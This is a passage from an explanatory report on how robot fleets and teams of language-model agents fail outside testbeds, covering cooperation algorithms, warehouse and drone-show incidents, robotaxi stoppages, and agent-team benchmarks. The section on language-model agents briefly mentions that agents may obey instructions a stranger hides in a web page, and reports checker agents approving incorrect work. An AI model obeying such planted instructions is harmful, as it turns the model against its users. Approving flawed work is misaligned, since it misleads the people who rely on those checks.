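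### Preparing for strangers in training

One remedy is to train with many different partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, an agent practices with a population of separately trained agents, including earlier, weaker versions of them. This fails when real partners do something that no agent in the population does. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The trained agent had practiced with partners who made onion soup, so it ignored the player's plan and made worthless mixed soups.

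*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) automatically generates new teammates that expose an agent's weaknesses. In two simulated games, this worked better with unfamiliar teammates than earlier methods did. But a generator can produce only behavior that its simulator allows, which may not include dropping a box or leaning on a robot.

A method that works with people in one game may not work in another. CoMeDi trains an agent on different conventions. In a user study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), it was the only method whose agents outscored an expert human partner when playing Overcooked with people. But *Moving Out* (2025) tested it in a game with realistic physics, where players move objects together. On one map, its task completion fell from 63% with familiar models of human players to 38% with unfamiliar ones. A method that learned from recorded human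 behavior fell only from 79% to 71% on that map, but lost about a third of its score on a second map.

Another remedy is to stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices. Suppose two strangers each have to pick one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pick the same one. A match on any of the first nine levers is worth 1 point, and a match on the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained through self-play settle on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of those at random earn only about 0.11 points on average. If both choose the tenth lever, they earn 0.9.

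Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, leads agents to the 0.9 lever by shuffling the labels of equivalent options differently for each agent during training. An agent can't rely on "the third lever" if its partner sees the levers in another order. In Hanabi, shuffling the colors raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable.

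Other-Play also improved scores with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so good cross-play with such similar agents was a poor guide to its performance with people.

Independent developers could agree to use Other-Play without sharing their code. Wolski and colleagues tested this in another game, Yokai, with 11 versions of the software. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The small gap is encouraging, but one research team wrote all the versions and had discarded another 11 that played badly even with their own partners.

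The developer also has to know which options are equivalent. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these equivalences is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) shows that agents can learn useful equivalences in Hanabi, including some that go beyond relabeling. On a real site, though, options that look equivalent often differ. For example, keeping left and keeping right aren't equivalent if a drain runs along one wall. This difference can also help, because both robots may learn to avoid the drain.

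A larger Hanabi test shows how much the choice of remedy matters. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built human-like partners from more than 100,000 two-player games by online players. Each method then played 1,000 games with them:

| Training method | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Practice with an imitation of people | 19.41 | 20 |
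| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Human-like partners with one another | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret a hint by what it literally reveals, without assuming a private code. It came close to the human-like partners' own score without any human data. Other-Play's median is far above its average, probably because most games went well and many others scored zero after three mistakes. For a robot team, occasional total failures could be worse than a slightly lower score every time.

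Agents that practiced with an imitation of people did well in two-player games but averaged only 11.89 in three-player games, for which the method had 1,221 recorded games to learn from instead of 1,858. The human-like partners are also computer models of players who share a published set of conventions, so these scores may not apply to people who have never heard of those conventions.

### Learning about a partner during the job

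A robot can also watch its partner and work out what kind of partner it is. If θ is the partner's type and o is what the robot has observed, Bayes' rule gives:

P(θ | o) ∝ P(o | θ) P(θ)

Suppose strangers are equally likely to be right-keepers, who keep right 90% of the time, or left-keepers, who keep right 10% of the time. After seeing a stranger keep right once, the robot can be 90% sure that the stranger is a right-keeper, and after seeing this twice, almost 99% sure. But it has to handle the first meeting without any evidence.

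*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) applies the idea to physical limits. A robot watches its partner, infers what the partner can't do, and plans how they should carry an object around obstacles. It succeeded in 92.6%, 85.2% and 63.0% of runs in three settings. A planner given the partner's limits in advance succeeded in 96.3%, 88.9% and 70.4%. Even perfect knowledge of the partner's limits would have prevented few of the failures in the hardest setting, so most were due to the difficulty of the task. Copying earlier behavior failed on every new task with obstacles.

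People also benefit from working with an agent that infers its partner's strategy. In a study with 119 participants, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) found that such an agent scored significantly higher than two strong alternatives. But each session lasted only four minutes, which left people little time to change their behavior once they understood the agent.

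A partner that changes later is harder to handle. If a robot has seen a teammate keep right 100 times and gives every observation equal weight, it must see the teammate keep left 100 times before it rates the two types as equally likely again. One way to handle this is change-point detection, the subject of *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which looks for the moment when old experience no longer predicts behavior well. A more sensitive detector lets fewer meetings go wrong before it reacts to a real change, but it is more likely to mistake an ordinary error for a change and discard good information.

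Adaptation can also fail when both robots adapt at once. If a robot that keeps right meets one that keeps left and each switches to the other's side, they block each other again. Letting only one of them switch solves this, but the robots then need another convention to decide which one switches.

### When a fixed team is enough

Private conventions are harmless, and may even be useful, if the same robots always work together, their policies and hardware stay fixed, and nobody else enters the site. Each robot then faces the same conditions every day. The self-play agents in Hanabi scored almost 24 with their own partners, and making them intelligible to unfamiliar partners would have brought little benefit in that setting.

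Repairs can break these conditions even when the software stays the same. If a mechanic replaces a worn motor, the robot may reach a crossing half a second earlier than its teammates learned to expect, so they are effectively working with a different partner. Swapping in a robot with slightly different sensors can cause the same problem.

Software updates are risky because retraining can settle on a different convention, even if the new version works perfectly with copies of itself. Suppose an update makes robots in a fleet of twenty keep left instead of right, and every pair meets equally often. If one robot has the update, 10% of meetings are between mismatched robots. The figure rises to 53% when ten have it and falls to zero when all twenty do. Updating one robot at a time therefore creates a problem that neither version has alone, although it usually limits the damage from a bug. The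 operator can test the old and new versions together first, or stop the fleet and update every robot at once, though a simultaneous update exposes all of them to any fault in the new version.

Operators cannot control how bystanders behave around a robot. Players in Overcooked had a reason to help the agent, but a shopper or a nurse may only want to get past. If people learn that a robot always gives way, they may stop making room for it, and a policy that worked in the first week could leave the robot stuck by the tenth. Making the robot stop less readily might change people's behavior again, but it would also make a collision more likely while they adjusted.

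## Fleets in regular service: controlled conditions and shared failures

Operators of large fleets often keep bystanders away from the robots, which stops the bystanders from adapting to them. Some of these fleets have worked for years. They are the strongest evidence against a general claim that robot teams fail outside the testbed, though some work in far more open surroundings than others.

### Warehouses

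Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and had robots in more than 300 buildings. Many of the robots belong to a line that began with Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. Each of these low, wheeled robots drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who picks out the goods.

Each robot finds its position by reading square codes on the floor. If it reads a new code every meter, a heading error of one degree puts it less than 2 centimeters off course before the next correction. Fences keep people out of the robots' area. A worker who has to enter wears a vest that the robots can detect, so the robots slow down or steer away. Central software assigns jobs and reserves stretches of floor, so a robot that turns slowly makes the next one wait instead of causing a collision.

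Even in these controlled conditions, finding the fastest collision-free routes for hundreds of robots takes too much computation, so planners use good routes that may not be the fastest. Amazon said in 2025 that DeepFleet, a new AI model for coordinating its robots, would cut their travel time by 10%. That is valuable for a fleet this size, but the robots were already working in hundreds of buildings without DeepFleet. The floor codes, fences and central control probably account for more of the success.

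Amazon has started to remove some of the fences between robots and workers. Proteus, which it introduced in 2022, moves carts among workers. These conditions are closer to an open environment, although Amazon still controls the floor, the lighting and who comes in.

In a tightly packed fleet, a small accident can also stop everything. In July 2021, three robots collided at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado and started a fire. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid they ran on but shut down the whole warehouse.

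### Drone light shows

Shows in China have flown more than 10,000 drones at once, far more than any military trial of autonomous drones described so far. The best public account of how such a show works is *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) final report on a show that failed in Melbourne in July 2023. A designer had fixed every movement of the 500 drones in advance. Each drone stored a list of timed positions and light colors and followed it independently. The drones passed within about 1.5 meters of one another and had no sensors to avoid collisions.

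This works only if every drone is in its planned position. A fixed receiver near the launch site corrected the drones' satellite positions, which reduced errors from several meters to centimeters. CCAST's drones lacked this accuracy and needed five meters between them on the ground. The Melbourne crew also checked for radio interference, and boats kept other vessels out of the area below.

A successful drone show is good evidence that a thousand small drones can fly reliably at the same time, but it provides almost no evidence about coordination because the drones never have to respond to one another.

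### Robotaxis

Robotaxis drive among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars without fences or floor codes, so they are the best evidence that better algorithms can handle an open environment. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go operated in 22 cities and had completed more than 17 million rides by October 2025, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

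Waymo limits where and when its cars drive. It maps each district in detail before opening service there, suspends service in some conditions, and employs remote staff who provide guidance when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed. Central software assigns rides, but each car drives independently and treats other Waymos much like the rest of the traffic, so the safety record is mostly evidence about individual cars.

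Cars in the same fleet can cause problems for one another. In 2024, Waymos in a San Francisco parking lot kept honking at one another at night because each was programmed to warn vehicles that came too close. The honking made sense among human drivers, but Waymo had to change it for a lot full of its own cars.

Waymo's cars also kept meeting unexpected situations as service spread to 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into work zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Rivers reports that Waymo later recalled its whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police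 signaled by hand.

Cones and police officers take precedence over the map, so even a good map can mislead a car in these cases. The cases suggest that part of Waymo's success came from its choice of roads. But the cars still had to handle millions of miles of ordinary traffic on those roads, so algorithms explain much more of their success than they do in a warehouse or a drone show.

### A hundred cars in Nashville traffic

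The CIRCLES experiment changed the surroundings even less. When one driver brakes on a busy freeway, the next brakes slightly harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels back through the traffic. CIRCLES, a group of American universities working with carmakers and Tennessee's transportation department, tested whether a few automated cars could damp these waves. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb some of the braking ahead instead of passing it on.

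The test ran on Interstate 24 from November 14 to 18, 2022, with trained drivers, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. INFORMS's *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023) describes a fleet of 100 Nissan Rogues, Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s. The software controlled only the cars' speed, and the drivers steered. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that 276 cameras on tall roadside poles recorded the traffic on a 4.2-mile stretch.

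Some of the controllers were trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed real Interstate 24 traffic in a single lane. In simulation, automating 4% of the cars cut fuel use by more than 15% on stretches with many traffic waves. Field data suggest energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars, according to *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025).

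The two results measure different things, so their similarity can't show that the transfer gap was zero. The field figure covers traffic near the controlled cars. Nobody could rerun the same morning without those cars, and traffic waves vary a lot from day to day. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, published in 2025, describes an experiment that used several control algorithms and was evaluated partly with a traffic simulation, which also makes it harder to credit one learned policy with the savings.

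*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), a later study, got more data by sending virtual vehicles through nine weeks of recorded rush-hour traffic from the same road, which produced more than 500,000 paths. This method can estimate how much emissions could fall if the waves were smoothed, but not how much a real fleet would reduce them, because the recorded drivers can't react to the virtual cars.

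CIRCLES is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work in real traffic, but weaker evidence about learned teamwork. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the method as scaling up single-agent algorithms. Each car could help a little by itself, and the cars had no shared task that would fail if one dropped out. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* presents evidence that a single automated car can damp waves in dense traffic.

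A neighboring project did use multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes software that set the limits on 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24. The agents went straight from a simulator to the freeway, and the safety rules left their choices unchanged up to 98% of the time. This is one of the clearest successes for a learned team in an open environment. The task was easier because the signs don't move, which avoids mobile-robot failures such as getting lost, colliding or blocking a doorway, and because the safety rules excluded unacceptable limits in advance.

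### One cause, ten stopped vehicles

A fleet whose vehicles each have an excellent record can still stop all at once. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one fault or event disables several machines together. The cause may be a bad software update, a radio outage, a gust of wind or a shortage of remote staff.

Suppose each of ten vehicles stops on a given day with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The probability that all ten stop on the same day is:

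0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If ten vehicles share one cause that stops them all, and it occurs on a given day with probability 0.001, then the probability that all ten stop together that day is at least 0.001. That is 10¹⁷ times the probability without the shared cause.

| | Independent stops | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a particular vehicle stops on a given day | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Average vehicle stops in 1,000 days, ten vehicles | 100 | 10 |
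| Probability that all ten stop on a given day | 10⁻²⁰ | At least 10⁻³ |

A real fleet has both kinds of failure. If c is the probability of the shared cause, p the probability that a vehicle stops for reasons of its own, and n the number of vehicles, then:

P(all stop) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With the figures above, the shared cause raises a single vehicle's chance of stopping only from 1% to about 1.1%, a change that is hard to notice in stops per vehicle. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of a machine's failures its beta factor. Here it is about 9%, but these shared failures account for practically every day on which the whole fleet stops.

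Small trials seldom reveal such a cause. In a 30-day trial, ten vehicles would have about three stops from individual faults, enough to start finding and fixing those faults, but only a 3% chance of encountering the shared cause. A thousand vehicles would produce far more data on individual faults, but the chance of encountering the shared cause would not change, because it has only one independent opportunity to occur each day, regardless of fleet size. A trial would have to last almost two years to have an even chance of encountering it.

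A fleet's size can also cause shared failures. Ten cars won't overload a control room or a radio channel that a thousand would, so a small trial can run for years without showing the problem.

### Drones over water

The Melbourne show illustrates how a small test can miss a shared cause of failure. The evening before, the crew planned to test part of the show with ten drones. The wind was above the drones' limit of 15.6 knots, so the crew cut the test to a short hover at 10 meters, which went well.

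The next evening, wind readings at ground level stayed below the limit. Higher up, the wind exceeded the limit, and on the way to the show area it reached more than twice the limit. Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 were reporting errors. About two minutes into the flight, the control computer began to lose contact with almost 400 drones. Of the 500 drones, 427 fell into the harbor.

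Procedures that work for one drone didn't work for hundreds. A drone in trouble can return automatically to its launch point, but the drones can't avoid one another, so sending the whole fleet back would probably have caused many collisions. The pilot had flown 32 shows and test flights without seeing more than one autopilot failure at a time, but this time there were up to ten.

The control computer displayed the wind speed, but it had no alarm, and the crew didn't know the display existed. The operator now sends up a single drone to measure the wind before a show, and has added points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB also recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm. The wind test takes little effort because one drone can detect wind that would affect the whole fleet.

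A similar failure occurred at the Vivid Sydney festival on May 25, 2026, when 89 drones fell during a show. The show was one of 22 planned, each with 1,000 drones, according to the NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay*. DroneXL (2026) reports that 83 of the fallen drones landed in the water and six on the boardwalk, with no injuries.

The operator, Skymagic, blamed radio-frequency interference, according to SBS's *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. Interference might have corrupted the drones' satellite positions or broken their radio link to the ground.

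The operator's explanation, interference, is plausible but is not an official finding. When ATSB (2026) opened its investigation, it classed the accident partly as a data-link problem and expected to finish in the last quarter of the year. The failures almost certainly had some shared cause, even if it was not interference. If each drone had an independent 1% chance of failing, the probability of losing 89 or more out of 1,000 would be below 10⁻⁵⁰.

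Organizers replaced the remaining shows with fireworks. Robotics researchers Mejias and Roberts (2026) argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that companies and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and think too little about what an aircraft should do after one. Drone shows handle this fairly well by keeping people out of the area where the drones might fall, but a delivery drone over a city can't rely on that.

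### San Francisco in the dark

On December 20, 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for responses on streets that were already jammed.

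Waymo also says that the same procedure had been effective in smaller outages. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote staff, who take half a minute over each request and can therefore answer 20 per minute. A car normally asks once every two hours, but after every ten minutes of driving in dark streets. Once the staff are fully busy, the time T in minutes between a request and its answer satisfies:

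D/(10 + T) + L/(120 + T) = 20

where D is the number of cars in dark streets and L the number in lit ones.

| Share of cars in dark streets | Requests per minute at first | Time to get an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Half a minute | 3 |
| One-tenth | 14 | About half a minute | 7 |
| One-third | 31 | 7 minutes | 140 |
| All | 80 | 30 minutes | 600 |

An outage across a tenth of the city doubles the number of requests and causes almost no delay. An outage a little over three times as large leaves about 140 cars stopped in the road. The real effect could be worse, because stopped cars block other cars, including Waymos.

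Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and it stresses the risk when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Neither source reports how many cars stalled for each reason, so it is unclear how much of the trouble extra staff would have prevented. The 7,000 crossings are also weak evidence of the failure rate without a count of the cars that got stuck.

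Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Its main remedy was a software update that gives every car information about regional power failures, so it can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, if each car on a dark street sent a request every 50 minutes instead of every ten, the same ten people could handle a blackout across the whole city. Handling it without changing the cars would mean hiring 40 more people, most of whom would usually have nothing to do.

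Fewer requests also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. Dropping some of the checks seems reasonable, because Waymo introduced them as a precaution in its early days and now has far more experience with dark signals. But the update goes to the whole fleet, so if it makes cars proceed too readily at some unusual junction, every car will have the same fault.

A blackout is also one of the milder disasters a city can face. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a news service report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, take down the phone network and block streets at once, so the instruction to pull over might never reach the cars.

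### Later stoppages

A larger stoppage began in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Apollo Go cars started stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m. in the city, where Baidu had more than 1,000 of them (Caixin Global, 2026). A police officer quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) said at least 100 were affected. Some stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars, but no injuries were reported.

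Police blamed a "system failure", and early reports gave no more precise cause. Unlike the San Francisco incident, this one had no citywide emergency to explain it. Stopping is usually a safe response when one car loses contact or detects a fault, but it becomes a hazard when a hundred cars do it on fast roads. A car that can reach the shoulder without outside help is safer, but it needs enough working sensors and computing power to do so.

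Waymo tried to act earlier when a storm flooded the San Francisco Bay Area on November 18, 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and the flooding disabled another. Two known stranded cars is much better than widespread gridlock, but Waymo had warning of the storm, which it usually wouldn't have of a power cut. Because Waymo limited the damage by taking cars off the road, the episode is better evidence of careful management than of the cars' ability to drive through floods.

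Operators can also update only part of the fleet at a time, so that a fault in the new software can stop only the vehicles running it. This works better for robotaxis, which rarely depend on one another's behavior, than for closely coordinated robots, whose old and new versions may follow different conventions.

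## Teams of language-model agents outside their benchmarks

A fault in shared software can stop a hundred robotaxis at once. Teams of language-model agents have a similar weakness because their members often run on the same model. Each agent is a language model (a program that generates text) that works in a loop and can use software tools. These teams have no wheels or radios, so they avoid many of the problems robots have in the field. But they still have to divide up work, pass on information and deal with customers, websites and other companies' agents.

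### How such a team works

Each agent has a role, which its instructions describe in ordinary language, and a set of tools, such as web search or database access. The agents send one another text messages, and many teams also share files or a task list.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to organize a team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program simply joins their answers together. A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work and combines the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange some messages directly.

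*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) describes a centralized team for customer service. Only the orchestrator talks to the customer. If the customer wants to change a flight, the orchestrator updates its task list and can ask a policy advisor whether the rules allow the change. The advisor returns the relevant lines of the policy. The orchestrator then instructs a database agent to look up or change a record. Each instruction allows up to four lookups or a single change.

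The team also needs a rule for when to stop. Yang and Shi end a conversation after 200 steps or ten errors, or when the team has used up its allowance of generated text. Buntz (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that his job is now "to write loops" that keep an agent working until it meets a defined condition. A program can easily check a condition such as "all the tests pass", but an agent usually has to judge for itself whether "the report is good enough", and it may stop too early.

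### Which robot failures have a counterpart

| Problem in robot teams | Counterpart among language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Outdated position or map | An agent works from an old copy of a file |
| Two robots do the same task | Two agents do the same research or write the same code |
| Lost messages | The message arrives, but its summary omits something important |
| Crowded radio channel | Long messages use up the text an agent can read or write |
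| Partners with other conventions | Customers and other companies' agents |
| One fault stops every machine | Every agent has the same model's blind spots |
| Wheel slip, gusts and collisions | None |

Some of these problems are easier to solve in software. A file system can reject an edit made to an old copy. A team can restore a damaged file from a backup, but it can't easily take back a payment or an email.

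Unfamiliar partners are less of a problem for language-model agents in one respect, because the agents can explain themselves in English and have less need of the private conventions that ruined cross-play in Hanabi. But an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language may obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or message.

### What goes wrong in recorded runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks for agent teams. Most of the runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking.

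Misalignment between agents made up 32.3% of the failures. Agents seldom withheld information (0.8%) or ignored what another agent told them (1.9%). They more often strayed from the task (7.4%) or went ahead without asking for necessary clarification (6.8%). Disobeying the task's instructions, which counts as a design failure, made up 11.8%. In another 9.1%, a checker approved incorrect work.

A single agent can also disobey instructions or stray from a task, so these percentages don't show how much of the loss came from teamwork. They suggest better checking would help. Many of the existing checks were superficial. In case studies, redesigning a team raised success by 9.4%, and adding a check raised it by 15.6%.

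The overall failure rates are out of date. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (January 2026) applied the same categories to agents that diagnose problems and found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash than with the other models tested. Checking failures were still a strong sign that a run would fail.

A newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), focuses on runs that ended in a wrong answer. Studying these runs is a sensible way to find out how errors spread, but it can't show how often the same behaviors occur in successful runs. If agents interrupt one another just as often when they succeed, preventing interruptions may not help.

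### An error passed down a chain

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that when one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, an unchecked error can pass down the whole chain. Suppose five agents work in sequence, each has a 10% chance of making an error, and any error spoils the final result. Without a checker, the result is correct about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Now add a checker after each agent that catches 80% of errors and never rejects correct work. When it catches an error, the agent tries again with the same 90% chance of success, and nobody checks the second attempt. The probability that a step comes out right is:

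0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972

All five steps are correct 0.972⁵ = 87% of the time. A single check at the end works less well, even if it catches the same share of bad results, because the whole chain then has to run again and may produce a new error.

| | Correct results | Repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 59% | None |
| One check at the end | 78% | 33% |
| A check after every agent | 87% | 8% |
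| The same, but the checker can't see half of the errors | 72% | 4% |

The last row shows what can happen if the checker runs on the same model as the other agents and shares some of their blind spots. It catches 80% of the errors it can see but only 40% of all errors.

Handoffs can fail in different ways, so one kind of check may not be enough. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists four types of failure from an earlier study: data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. For a customer refund, these might be a missing order number, confusion about which order the agents mean, a wrong amount, and a request sent to an agent that can't issue refunds. Checking only that every field is filled in would catch the missing number but not the wrong amount.

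*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes examples from teams of agents that answered prediction-market questions. In one, agents working in sequence settled on a confident probability, although the later agents hadn't checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another, agents criticized one another's answers, and the group suppressed a correct minority view. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often either problem occurs.

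### One agent or several

Kim and colleagues provide the comparison with single agents that the failure taxonomies lack. They tested nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. The average success rates, rounded, were:

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Team with an orchestrator |
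|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Financial research divides naturally into parts. One agent can read the news while others study company filings and business operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting doesn't divide well. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item in three turns. A team assigned separate agents to the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, though only the crafting agent was necessary.

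Across all the tasks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, debating teams 47.7%, and teams with an orchestrator 46.3%. The teams gained almost nothing on average, but debating teams needed about 26 turns and teams with an orchestrator about 28, while a single agent needed seven. Hybrid teams needed 44 turns and succeeded slightly less often.

Part of the extra effort was duplicated work. Kim and colleagues report redundancy scores of 0.41 to 0.50 for the teams. However, they define redundancy in one place as the fraction of subtasks that several agents performed and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs, so it is unclear how much work the teams repeated.

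The study reports that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents generated. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, on 63% of tasks compared with about 53%. The amplification score also didn't significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

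Mixing models, which might help a team avoid shared blind spots, helped little in a test on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger model in the mix. The test covered only 13 combinations, so other mixtures might do better.

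Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that a team helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts when the single agent succeeds more often. In a check on two of the benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best of the four kinds of team would beat a single agent.

The check is weaker than it looks because each score came from only 20 tasks. Suppose a single agent and a team would both succeed 45% of the time in the long run. The single agent's score on 20 tasks would have a standard deviation of 11 points, so the agent could easily score 35% through bad luck. The team would then seem to improve on a weak single agent, just as the rule predicts. Chance can't explain differences as large as those in finance and crafting, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

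### Serving customers

Yang and Shi tested the rule in about 7,950 customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They used six small or mid-sized models, two each from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.2 played the customer. They measured each model's ability on separate tasks to avoid the problem with lucky and unlucky scores.

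The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted that a team would help, it lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it generated 5.5 times as much text.

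Yang and Shi had hoped the extra agents would prevent wrongful changes to the customer database, but found no measurable reduction. Instead, the team of agents more often ran out of its allowance or failed to act.

The team also had a serious design flaw. The orchestrator had no access to the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change a record weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment. The result is therefore strong evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against teams in general.

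The result also depended on which model simulated the customer. The combination that had tied when GPT-5.2 played the customer showed a 10-point lead for the team when GPT-4.1 did. Rankings of swarm software can also depend on the simulator.

Real customers may be harder to serve than simulated ones. Yang and Shi cite a study in which one agent's success rate on shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer changed. With real people in the United States, the rate was 45.2%, but on a smaller selection of tasks chosen to balance their difficulty, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure the transfer gap. Yang and Shi also cite evidence that many simulated customers are too cooperative.

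Some tasks require the customer to act as well as talk, for example by changing a phone setting. In another study that Yang and Shi cite, GPT-4.1's success rate was about 18 points lower when it had to guide a customer through such steps than when it controlled all the tools itself. This drop resembles the coordination part of a robot team's transfer gap because it appeared only when the agent had to work with someone else.

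### A market run by agents

In 2025, Microsoft built a simulated market to study agents that represent different owners. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a version with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer's agent searches for a restaurant or contractor, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's gain is:

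U = V × F − P

V is what the purchase is worth to the customer, P is its price, and F is 1 if it includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. A customer who values a meal at $22 and pays $11 gains $11, but loses $11 if they need parking and the restaurant has none.

With perfect search, which gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Results were worse with ordinary keyword search. Like the overhead cameras in a robot arena, perfect search does a difficult part of the job that the agents would have to do themselves elsewhere.

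When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain also fell, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

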